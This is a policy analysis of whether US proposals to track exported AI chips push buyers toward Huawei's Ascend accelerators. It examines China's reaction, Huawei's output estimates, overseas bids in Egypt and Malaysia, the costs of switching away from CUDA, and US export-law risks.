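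In August 2025, Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told Bloomberg that Beijing seemed to be using regulatory uncertainty to create a captive market big enough to absorb Huawei's supply, while allowing enough H20 purchases to meet real needs. That autumn's tiny sales suggest that Beijing was stricter than he expected, but his description fits the limited H200 approvals of 2026 well. Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* also reports that Chinese data centres must buy at least half their AI chips from domestic manufacturers. This quota guarantees sales for Chinese chipmakers, but it would be an odd response to a backdoor, because data centres could still buy up to half their chips from foreign manufacturers.

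The bill's progress is another reason to doubt that tracking was decisive. When the regulator cited the bill in July 2025, it had not moved since its introduction. By the summer of 2026, a House committee had approved it unanimously and it was heading for the annual defence bill. If tracking had been Beijing's main concern, import restrictions should have tightened over that period. Instead, Nvidia's Hopper shipments rose from none in the quarter to April to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October. Chinese companies' need for computing power may have outweighed the security worry by then, but that would also mean the worry was not overriding.

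Lutnick's remarks probably mattered in the summer of 2025. According to the Financial Times, some senior Chinese leaders found them "insulting", and three agencies stepped up their efforts against the H20 in response. Tom's Hardware notes that his talk of addiction recalls the Opium Wars, in which Britain forced China to legalise opium. The timing fits the remarks at least as well as it fits tracking. But one interview can't explain guidance issued ten months earlier, and it is unlikely to explain the 600,000 chips stuck in Hong Kong sixteen months later.

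Washington's changing export policy gave Chinese companies another reason to look for other suppliers. In 2025 it banned sales of the H20 to China, allowed them again three months later and then asked for a share of the revenue. A company planning a data centre could not be sure of getting spare parts or a second batch of the same chip. Beijing had already said in 2024 that one of its aims was to prepare for more US restrictions.

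Chinese antitrust regulators preliminarily found that Nvidia broke the conditions for its purchase of the networking firm Mellanox by following US export controls and selling China degraded products (Game Industry Library (2026)).

Tracking probably helped officials who already wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, and it may have made the pressure start some weeks or months earlier. It also gave regulators a legal basis for intervening, since China's cybersecurity and data laws let them summon a company over security risks but not over the country it comes from. There is little sign that Beijing would have welcomed large H20 imports if Congress had never discussed tracking.

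### What Chinese companies still wanted

The Chinese government turned away from Nvidia much more than Nvidia's Chinese customers did. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered over 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with US export rules, according to an October 2026 Reuters report cited by AsiaOne. At list prices the cards would cost more than $35 billion, well above Nvidia's total sales to Chinese-headquartered customers in the year to January 2026. The orders may not be filled, and Beijing could still intervene. But although regulators had pressed these companies over the H20 a year earlier, the companies evidently still trusted Nvidia's hardware enough to want much more of it.

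Buyers on the unofficial market have paid a premium for Nvidia too. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Servers with newer Blackwell chips, which the US bars from sale to China, cost more than 20 million yuan. These were asking prices, and they reflect scarcity as well as demand, but buyers who expected the US government to find or disable their chips would presumably want a discount.

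Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips abroad. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of having been trained on Blackwell chips. It cites the export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens as saying that some of this training may have happened in foreign data centres. It also cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that November's rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese customers could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. If the forecast is even roughly right, Chinese demand for Nvidia's computing power far exceeds the company's direct sales to China.

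Renting is an imperfect test of how a company feels about tracking. If someone disabled a rented cluster in Malaysia, the Chinese tenant could move its work elsewhere more easily than a Shanghai bank could if its own servers were disabled. The tenant might also care less about a location check, since the chip is already outside China. But renters trust American hardware with their models and data, which suggests they don't strongly fear backdoors.

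This demand also makes it hard to tell how much business Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese designers gained. A company that could not get an H20 might have bought an Ascend chip, but it might equally have rented Blackwells in Johor, paid a smuggler or gone without. Nvidia's lost revenue is therefore a poor measure of its rivals' gains. Investors expected Cambricon to benefit. Its shares rose by the daily limit of 20 per cent after news of official guidance against the H20 in September 2024, and again in August 2025. Only the second rise came after the tracking bill.

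### How far the case applies to other countries

Of the industry's arguments, China's case best supports TechNet's, which concerns foreign governments more than individual buyers. Chinese officials saw American proposals as a threat and told companies how to respond, and the companies bought less than they wanted. The case gives much less support to ITI's claim that customers themselves would lose trust, because Chinese customers kept looking for ways to get Nvidia chips.

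Few other governments could do what Beijing did. Chinese regulators can ask a private company to explain its choice of supplier, and the company knows that ignoring an informal notice may lead to a fine. Even so, some companies ignored the 2024 guidance. The Malaysian or German government would find it harder to make a private cloud company buy slower chips, though it could still set conditions for its own data centres.

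China also wants to protect its own chipmakers. Refusing Nvidia's H20 chips helped Huawei and kept the money in the country. If Malaysia told its data centres to avoid American chips, most would have to import from China instead, and the government would have to decide whether it trusted Beijing more than Washington.

Chinese buyers also have more reason to worry about tracking than buyers elsewhere, because the controls exist to keep advanced chips out of China. A successful location check in Johor protects the owner by showing that the chips have not gone to China. A licensed H20 in Shanghai would pass the same check, but its owner would have reason to worry about how the US government might use the information if relations got worse.

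China's regulator reacted to a bill that had not left committee and to a shutdown function that the bill did not require. Huizenga's clauses on kill switches came almost a year after the summons. Officials in other countries could easily react the same way, forming their opinion of tracking from the strictest proposal in Washington long before Congress settles on a milder one.

Lutnick's interview may also worry other governments. He described the reasoning behind the American AI exports programme in unusually blunt terms. A government that dislikes being dependent could object to that strategy even if Congress dropped tracking.

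## How many accelerators non-US suppliers can sell abroad, and to whom they have sold

A buyer who objects to tracking can replace American chips only if another supplier can deliver accelerators. Huawei is the obvious candidate, but estimates of its 2026 output, measured in computing power, range from about 1 to 4 per cent of American output, and Chinese customers already want more than it can make. Since 2025 Huawei has offered or promoted Ascend chips in the Gulf, South-East Asia, South Korea, Latin America and Egypt. As of late August 2026, nobody had confirmed a completed export, and no prospective buyer was known to have mentioned tracking.

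### Huawei's output in 2026

Accelerators differ so much in speed that chip counts are a poor measure of supply. Researchers often convert the counts into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would do the same amount of arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI computing, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips this year, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. It estimates the computing power of Huawei's chips at 880,000 H100-equivalents, which is 3.8 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million, or 6 per cent at the top of its uncertainty range.

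Huawei's total includes about 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which have relatively slow memory, 320,000 950DTs, which have faster memory, and 430,000 older 910Cs. A 950 does about half the arithmetic of an H100, so the 1.07 million 950s equal about 535,000 H100-equivalents. The other 345,000 H100-equivalents must come from the 910Cs, at about 0.8 each. The older chip counts for more partly because it contains more silicon and partly because Epoch AI has to rate it on a different kind of arithmetic. Huawei made many 910Cs with foreign parts that it can no longer buy legally. As those parts run out, its chip count could rise faster than its computing power.

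The Institute for Progress (IFP) has a lower estimate, forecasting that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, against 6.89 million for the United States. Huawei's output would then be 0.9 to 2.3 per cent of the US figure. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, cited the forecast in *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June, and rounded the percentage to 1–2 per cent.

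One way to compare the two estimates is BIS's rating system, which multiplies a chip's operations per second (in trillions) by the number of bits in each operation. By Epoch AI's figures, the B300 scores 13,500 × 4 = 54,000 and the H100 scores 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800, so one B300 counts as about 3.4 H100s.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei's output as published | Huawei in H100-equivalents | American output in H100-equivalents | Huawei as a share of American output |
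|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, low | 62,000 B300-equivalents | 210,000 | 23.5 million | 0.9% |
| IFP, high | 160,000 B300-equivalents | 550,000 | 23.5 million | 2.3% |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 1.5 million chips | 880,000 | 23 million (Nvidia only) | 3.8% |
| Epoch AI, only chips with advanced memory made in China | 240,000 chips | about 120,000 | 23 million (Nvidia only) | 0.5% |

The conversion is rough because Epoch AI compares most chips only on 8-bit arithmetic. A B300 is worth fewer H100s on that measure, so IFP's figures for Huawei would be even lower. The 950PRs may explain much of the gap between the estimates. Without them, Epoch AI's total would fall to about 505,000, within IFP's range.

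Feith used the low figure to argue for stricter export controls, including the Chip Security Act, and that argument is stronger if Huawei is weak. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei is higher, and the group has published its model and inputs, so its estimate is the better basis for an upper bound.

Huawei's own plans are harder to interpret because reports mix chips with dies, the pieces of silicon inside them. According to *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a 2025 Bloomberg report in Gulf News, the company planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in all. Each 910C contains two dies, so 1.6 million dies would be enough for 800,000 two-die chips, including the 600,000 910Cs. Epoch AI cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million finished units this year. If both reports are right, Huawei has raised its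 target considerably.

### What holds production back

Huawei depends mainly on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to manufacture its dies. US controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so SMIC has to use older machines in slower, more complicated ways. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC gets far fewer good dies from each wafer (the silicon disc on which dies are made) than Taiwan's TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. It also cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend processor takes about eight months to make, from starting the wafer to finishing the processor, compared with about three months for similar TSMC processes. Even if SMIC started extra wafers as soon as a large number of foreign orders arrived in January, Huawei would have few additional chips before September.

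But SMIC's capacity is probably no longer the tightest limit. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in 2025 that SMIC would have enough advanced capacity for Ascend by the end of that year. In its baseline scenario, Ascend production needed at most 20,000 wafers a month, out of an estimated capacity of at least 45,000.

The bigger constraint is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies placed beside the processor. Thousands of tiny wires connect the two, so data moves much faster than from ordinary memory. An accelerator without enough HBM is idle much of the time, waiting for data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity.

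Huawei worked around the shortage in 2026 by giving half its chips slower memory. The chip with slower memory, the 950PR, suits the first stage of answering a request, when a model processes the user's text, because that stage needs a lot of arithmetic and relatively little data movement. It is less suited to the next stage, when the model generates its answer. A foreign customer who wants one type of chip for everything would prefer the 950DT, but Epoch AI expects only 320,000 of those.

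Other Chinese designers add little to the exportable supply. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are expanding production of their own accelerators, but they compete with Huawei for Chinese-made HBM. Epoch AI therefore assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's output will fall from 75 per cent in 2026 to 65 per cent in 2028.

Demand within China further limits exports. Feith notes that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called a shortage of advanced chips the main constraint on their plans. He also cites an estimate that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power. That implies a total of around 2 million H100-equivalents, which Chinese companies already find too small. Huawei's entire output for 2026 would increase that total by less than half.

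Beijing could still tell Huawei to export for diplomatic reasons, and Huawei may want foreign customers enough to make Chinese ones wait. The defence bill's tracking requirement might make some foreign buyers more interested in Ascends, but the bill's limits on selling Nvidia chips to China would probably keep more Ascends there.

### Offers and sales outside China

The first public announcement of a large foreign purchase came in May 2025, when Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said the country would deploy 3,000 Huawei Ascend accelerators by 2026 as part of a national AI project. Her office withdrew the remarks about a day later, and Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia.

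That year Huawei also approached buyers in the Gulf and South-East Asia, including Thailand. Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*, reports that Huawei had only a couple of thousand processors to offer and proposed its second-best model because it could not make enough 910Cs. No sale followed. Huawei promoted its 950-series chips at an event in South Korea in 2025. Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, reports that the company was still considering Latin America in June 2026.

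The most detailed offer is to Egypt. In August 2026 Huawei responded to a government tender by offering 1,408 of its 950-series chips for training models and 600 chips, either 950-series or the older 910B, for two clusters that would run trained models. It promised to build everything in 12 months. The 2,008 chips are about 0.13 per cent of Huawei's estimated output for the year. If all were 950s, they would be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, fewer than one large neocloud might order from Nvidia at once.

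Egypt wanted the data centres for military, surveillance and other government work, according to الاقتصادية's *هواوي" تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي.. وواشنطن تتحرك*. A buyer with such uses in mind has more reason than most to dislike a US location check, so the Egyptian tender is a good place to look for the reaction the industry predicted from buyers. No Egyptian official is reported to have mentioned location checks, but officials buying computers for the military would be unlikely to explain their reasons publicly.

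The US government responded by trying to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Lee (2026), in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*, reports that Egypt's communications minister met an American consortium after Xi Jinping's visit in September, and that Egypt soon announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt data centre based on Nvidia technology. This appears to be the private venture of Vodafone Business, Cassava Technologies and Elsewedy Electric that Tanner describes in *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy Electric form Africa Data Centers Egypt*. If so, it may not replace the government clusters in Huawei's bid, whose outcome is unknown, and Egypt could end up with both. The episode also gives other governments a reason to invite a Huawei bid even if they would rather buy American, since doing so may bring them a better American offer.

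Malaysia was considering Huawei chips again in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, summarises a Bloomberg report that the government was leaning towards 910Cs for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million). State-linked Telekom Malaysia manages the project, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. The government had signed nothing, and the number of chips was unclear. If it spent the entire budget on chips at $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT, it would get about 25,000, or 20,000 H100-equivalents at 0.8 H100s per chip. G42's first approved purchase, of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, was about six times as large in H100-equivalents, if a GB300 performs about as well as a B300.

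The project is meant to give Malaysia more control over national data, according to *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). That aim may or may not include avoiding American monitoring. Egypt's Nvidia-based project is also called "sovereign". A longer version of the Bloomberg story, *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026), quotes a person familiar with the talks as saying that the government regards the decision as purely commercial. It also reports Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim's view that Malaysia should be more than a consumer of technology developed elsewhere.

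If Malaysia goes ahead, it will be hedging, since its private data centres would still run mostly on American chips. Two months after the Bloomberg report, its trade minister also told their operators to comply with the new US rule on Chinese tenants.

| Place and date | Chips | Prospective buyer | Result | Reason reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, May 2025 | 3,000 | National AI project | Announcement withdrawn | Building a sovereign AI system |
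| Gulf and South-East Asia, including Thailand, 2025 | About 2,000 | Not public | No completed sale | None |
| South Korea, 2025 | None specified | None named | Promotion only | None |
| Latin America, June 2026 | None specified | None named | Huawei still considering it | None |
| Egypt, August 2026 | 2,008 | Government | Outcome of the tender unknown | Military, surveillance and other government computing |
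| Malaysia, September 2026 | Unclear | Government, through Telekom Malaysia | Nothing signed at the time | Control over national data; "purely commercial" |
| Overseas cloud customers, November 2026 | Not published | None named | On sale since 30 November | None |

Customers can also use Chinese accelerators without importing any. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that Huawei began selling access to Ascend 950 clusters to overseas customers on 30 November. Huawei says the service can keep a training job running for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes. No one has reported where the machines are, how many Huawei has set aside or who has signed up.

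Huawei had published the launch timetable in September, so the launch was not a response to the Fleet Intelligence requirement that Nvidia announced the same day. Still, a neocloud customer who dislikes Nvidia's new terms can now try a Chinese service without buying hardware. If the service's machines are in China, a foreign ministry would have to send its data there, which would defeat the purpose for many buyers who want national control. If they are abroad, Huawei has had to export scarce chips for them.

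Older Chinese technology deals in the Middle East are weak evidence of chip sales. Lee cites dozens of agreements in Saudi Arabia and the UAE since 2018, many of them for surveillance and smart-city systems, and calls Chinese involvement in the region "broader than it is deep". The largest deal with a disclosed value is a $206 million joint venture with the facial-recognition company SenseTime. These deals give Chinese companies useful contacts, but they don't show that customers have replaced American accelerators.

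Huawei still appears to be seeking buyers abroad. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that the company is exploring Malaysia and Egypt as markets, and that its next chip, the Ascend 960, should go on sale in 2027.

### Designers in South Korea, Japan, Europe and India

A buyer who distrusts both Washington and Beijing might prefer an accelerator from another country. South Korea has two serious candidates, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, which both design data-centre chips for inference. LG's AI research arm chose FuriosaAI's chip for its own models in 2025. In Japan, Preferred Networks designs the MN-Core series, which it first used in its own supercomputers. Axelera AI in the Netherlands and VSORA in France concentrate on inference. Britain's Graphcore built processors for both training and inference but struggled to sell them,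 and Japan's SoftBank bought the company in 2024. Indian designs are at an earlier stage, and India's national AI programme relies heavily on imported GPUs.

Most of these products are better suited to running models than to training large ones. Running a model may take only a few chips, but training a leading one requires thousands that constantly exchange results, so the supplier also needs fast networking and software that can handle failures. None of these companies ships nearly as many chips as Huawei.

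Non-US suppliers would also find it hard to expand quickly if buyers turned to them. Their more powerful designs need advanced manufacturing from TSMC or Samsung and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which only a handful of companies make. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia will take 52 per cent of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44 per cent in 2027 and 2028. Non-US suppliers would have to share the rest with AMD, Google, Amazon and all other buyers.

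Those three are American, so a foreign company cannot avoid the Chip Security Act by buying their chips or renting them through the cloud.

### When US rules reach foreign-designed chips

US export controls can apply to a chip that no American company designed or made. They cover a foreign product if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25 per cent. They can also cover it under a "foreign direct product" rule, which applies to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines, and most designers use American design software, so many modern accelerators could meet that part of the rule.

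The rest of the test concerns what the chip is, where it is going and who will receive it. The main threshold for accelerators is 4,800 of BIS's points, but it is lower for chips that fit a lot of processing into a small area. A powerful Korean accelerator sold to a bank in Seoul would normally fall outside the rule, but the same chip sold to a company in Shanghai could need a US licence, even if it never passed through the United States.

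The Chip Security Act as introduced defines covered chips by their US export classification, whatever the designer's nationality. If the final law keeps that definition, a Korean or French accelerator that falls under US controls might need tracking too. Tracking would then reduce the advantage that CSIS expects neutral countries to gain, at least for their most powerful chips and for sales that need US permission. Smaller inference chips below the thresholds would still not need tracking.

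Huawei is unlikely to install a tracking system for the US government, so US officials rely on prohibition for Chinese chips instead. An Ascend 950 scores about 8,000 points (2,000 × 4), well above the main threshold, and the Trump administration warned in 2025 that using a 910C anywhere could violate US export rules. Ascend buyers therefore avoid tracking but risk US enforcement of those rules. Huawei has also relied on supply from outside China. Epoch AI reports that in 2024 it obtained roughly $500 million of wafers from TSMC through an intermediary, and FDD Action notes that TSMC is under investigation after some of its chips were found in Huawei's 910B.

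The June 2026 text requires a "sufficient volume" of untracked foreign chips for a waiver. A few thousand Ascend chips in Egypt or Malaysia would probably fall short of that, even if a buyer had chosen them to avoid tracking.

### An upper bound on displacement

An upper bound on the effect comes from assuming that Huawei exports every chip it makes, leaving none for its Chinese customers, and that each unit of computing power it exports replaces one that a US company would otherwise have sold. Neither will happen, so the actual effect will be smaller.

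Nvidia's output is a convenient stand-in for demand outside China. It leaves out chips from AMD, Google and Amazon, which makes Huawei's share look too large, and includes chips that reach China, which has a smaller effect in the other direction. Most importantly, it includes chips sold to American buyers, whom the industry isn't worried about losing. The last column below therefore assumes, purely for illustration, that a third of Nvidia's output goes to buyers outside the US and China.

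| Scenario | Huawei's exports in H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's total output | Share of sales outside the US and China, if these are a third of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, everything exported | 880,000 | 3.8% | 11.5% |
| 2026, a tenth exported | 88,000 | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| 2028, Chinese-made HBM only, everything exported | about 1 million | 1% | 3% |
| 2028, tenfold HBM smuggling, everything exported | about 11 million | 11% | 33% |
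| 2028, tenfold HBM smuggling, a tenth exported | about 1.1 million | 1.1% | 3.3% |

In the scenario without smuggling, Huawei's share falls between 2026 and 2028 because the foreign stockpile runs out and Nvidia's output grows to nearly 100 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, which produced the tenfold scenario, calls it implausible. It would require Huawei to smuggle more than $40 billion of memory in one year.

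The 2028 baseline may be slightly too low, since it leaves out chips with slower memory. If Huawei made another 750,000 of those chips, and each were as fast as an H100 (twice as fast as a 950PR), its output would rise from 1 per cent of Nvidia's to about 1.75 per cent. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output of chips with Chinese-made HBM by memory speed, which matters more when a model is generating answers, at 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2 per cent in 2028. Feith suggests that a gap in US rules may let Chinese firms order advanced chips from TSMC and Samsung. That would ease the limits on manufacturing, but Huawei would still need memory.

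These figures rule out a mass move to Huawei in the next two years, but not a smaller, politically important one, because many national projects are small. Fifty projects the size of Egypt's tender would need about 100,000 chips, less than 7 per cent of Huawei's 2026 output. Nvidia would lose sales equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, or 0.2 per cent of its output, while engineers in up to fifty governments learned to use Ascends. This would barely affect American revenue, but it would noticeably affect which system governments build on.

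How much those sales would help Huawei improve depends on how scarce its chips are. At $20,000 a chip, Egypt's order would bring in about $40 million, and fifty such orders would bring in about $2 billion. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects $12 billion from AI chips this year. But while Chinese customers are waiting for every Ascend, Huawei could sell the chips it exports at home instead, so most of the money from foreign orders would not be extra. Foreign orders would matter more if Chinese memory production grew enough for Huawei to have chips left over after meeting demand at home.

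## What switching would cost a buyer

Even a buyer who could get Ascend chips would have to decide whether avoiding US tracking is worth the extra cost. In the worked example below, a data centre that only runs finished models would pay about 40 per cent more for the same work, and one that trains large models would pay about three and a half times as much. A cheap loan from the Chinese seller, or a long wait for Nvidia chips, could offset much of the 40 per cent difference.

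The buyer should leave only if

T > (C_alt − C_US) + S + L

T is the most the buyer would pay to avoid tracking. It covers compliance work and the value the buyer places on keeping information from the US government. It excludes fears the buyer would have even without tracking, such as a sudden refusal of licences. C_alt and C_US are the lifetime costs of doing the same computing work on non-US and US chips. S is the cost of moving software and staff, and L is the legal and security risk of using the new supplier.

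### The cost of the same computing work

In his June 2026 testimony, Feith said Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He cited McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which compares the two companies' published roadmaps. McGuire's current figure of about five times uses the Ascend 910C as Huawei's best chip. The newer Ascend 950 has lower rated computing performance than the 910C, so comparing Nvidia's chips with the 950 gives a gap of about seven times.

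The gap is smaller per dollar. Most of the specifications below come from Epoch AI, as do the assumed prices of the B300 and the 950DT. The 950PR has slower memory, and its price of 50,000 to 70,000 yuan comes from RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026). A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, and a teraflop is a trillion.

| | Nvidia B300 | Ascend 950DT | Ascend 950PR |
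|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit arithmetic | 13.5 petaflops | 2 petaflops | 2 petaflops |
| Memory | 288 GB | 96 or 144 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB per second | 4 TB per second | 1.6 TB per second |
| Price | About $40,000 | About $20,000 | $7,500–$10,500 |
| Teraflops per dollar | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.19–0.27 |
| Bandwidth per dollar (GB per second) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15–0.21 |

Training depends heavily on arithmetic, where Nvidia is well ahead even per dollar. Generating answers depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory, where the B300 and the 950DT tie per dollar. The 950PR has a low price, but a buyer would need five of them to match the bandwidth of one B300, and each needs its own place in a server, network links and electricity. That price is also what Chinese customers pay. Huawei's card with this chip falls short of the roadmap, at 1.56 petaflops and up to 112 GB of memory,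 according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*.

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 GPUs in one rack. Each Ascend does about a third as much 16-bit arithmetic as an Nvidia GPU, but Huawei's system has more than five times as many chips, so it reaches 300 petaflops against Nvidia's 180. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, also report that it has 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth. Nvidia's system is faster at 4-bit arithmetic, reaching 1,440 petaflops according to heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips*. Huawei's would reach only 1,200 even if its chips ran four times as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

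The larger system also uses much more electricity. Its chips are made with an older process, so each operation uses more energy, and the thousands of optical modules that connect them need power too. TechPowerUp gives about 560 kW for the CloudMatrix and 145 kW for the Nvidia rack. This works out to 1.9 kW per petaflop for the CloudMatrix and 0.8 for the Nvidia rack, so the same 16-bit work takes about 2.3 times as much electricity. Patel and colleagues put the ratio at 2.5 and argue that power is not a limiting factor in China. Power may well be a limiting factor in Singapore, where data centres compete for scarce grid capacity.

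Most performance figures for Huawei's Ascend chips come from the company itself. In a paper, Huawei researchers reported that each CloudMatrix chip could generate 1,943 tokens (pieces of text) per second. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* describes this as better than Nvidia's H100 on similar work. But a Huawei scientist said the paper was meant "to build confidence within the domestic technology ecosystem", according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working*.

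McGuire reports that researchers at DeepSeek, a customer, tested the Ascend 910C and concluded that it performs 60 per cent as well as Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's figures imply that the 910C's theoretical performance is about 80 per cent of the H100's, so its relative performance in the test was only about three-quarters of what those figures suggest.

Huawei's marketing abroad compares its 950PR with a weak Nvidia chip, the H20. Uko (2026), in *China’s Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market*, relays the company's claim that the 950PR runs models about 2.87 times as fast as the H20, reportedly at a quarter of the cost. But a Korean company can buy much better chips than the H20. McGuire puts the processing power of an H200 at more than six times that of an H20, so 2.87 H20s would have less than half the processing power of one H200.

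### Moving from CUDA to CANN

CUDA is the software that programmers use to run work on Nvidia's GPUs. It includes a driver that controls the hardware, a runtime that sends work to the chip, and libraries of ready-made routines for common operations such as multiplying tables of numbers. Most AI developers rarely deal with CUDA directly, because they write their models in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls the CUDA libraries for them. Huawei's equivalent is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks), first released in 2018. Forrester says CANN's layers mirror CUDA's and considers it a viable alternative, while Epoch AI thinks it is still years behind.

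A standard model that somebody has already adapted to Ascend chips may need few changes. Code tuned for Nvidia's chips is harder to move. Large developers write their own kernels, small programs that run directly on the chip, to speed up the operations they use most. Engineers have to rewrite these for CANN, check that the model still gives the same answers, and work out why it runs more slowly than it should. Epoch AI notes that the choice of serving software can change a model's speed more than tenfold on the same hardware. So a migrated model can give the right answers but run so slowly that the buyer needs many more chips.

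DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips is the best-known failure. Even with help from Huawei's engineers, the team could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek still plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). That is about half as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

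Other Chinese companies have also become more willing to buy Huawei's chips. Private technology firms had been reluctant to adopt the 910C in large numbers, despite a government campaign. Customer tests of the 950PR then went well, and ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order it, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI Chip Earns Credibility with ByteDance, Alibaba Orders* (2026). Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 950PR just won over Chinese customers by mimicking CUDA* attributes the change to CANN Next, a new version of Huawei's software. If that is right, the switching cost S has fallen in one chip generation.

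These companies employ thousands of engineers and have a government pushing them towards Huawei. A mid-sized data centre in Jakarta has neither and would probably depend on Huawei's staff for anything unusual. It would also have few working examples to visit. In late 2025 McGuire found no evidence of a large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company owned and ran.

Switching is harder for a neocloud because its customers bring their own software. If they wrote it for CUDA, the neocloud would have to either persuade them to rewrite it or find new customers, and it would probably have to cut its prices in both cases.

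Renting is the cheapest way to find out how hard a move would be. A buyer can try its models on the Ascend 950 service that Huawei Cloud opened to overseas customers on 30 November, and stop paying if they run badly. TechNode reports Huawei's claim that the service processes 20 per cent more tokens than its previous generation. A trial would give the buyer a much better estimate of S before it spent millions on hardware.

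### Legal and security risk

Anyone who uses an Ascend may be breaking US law. BIS set out the risk on 13 May 2025 in its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)*. General Prohibition 10 forbids people to buy, use, finance or service an item covered by US export rules if they know someone has broken those rules in connection with it. BIS considers a violation highly likely for any powerful Chinese accelerator. These chips depend on American software and machines, so the companies involved probably needed US licences to send the design to the factory and the finished chips back. If they had no licences, the prohibition can apply to every later owner of the chips.

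The guidance lists the 910B, 910C and 910D as examples, but BIS applies the same presumption to any Chinese-designed chip above its main performance threshold, which would include the 950. Penalties can include fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges. BIS tells buyers to confirm with their supplier that the necessary licences exist, and says it will not pursue anyone who obtains a chip solely for technical analysis.

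Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* reads BIS's guidance on Chinese AI chips as binding on foreign as well as American companies, and says that none of BIS's usual licence exceptions apply. According to Freshfields, having "reason to know" of a violation is enough for liability. A buyer would struggle to plead ignorance now that BIS has published its suspicions. Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, describes the guidance as notice to companies everywhere that the chips probably violate US rules.

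BIS soon softened its press release but kept the guidance in force. The release originally said that using Ascends "anywhere in the world" would violate US export controls. The Commerce Department later changed this to "the risks of using" Chinese chips, the Japan Times reports. The guidance still addressed companies "in the United States and abroad". In November 2026, BIS rescinded most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide reach of a provision that the guidance relies on, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS therefore still has a legal basis for acting against Ascend users.

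China's commerce ministry said on 21 May 2025 that anyone who implements the US measures, or helps to, may be violating China's anti-foreign sanctions law (Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025)). A company that does business in both countries could face trouble in the US for buying Ascend chips, and in China if it cites the US guidance as its reason for not buying them.

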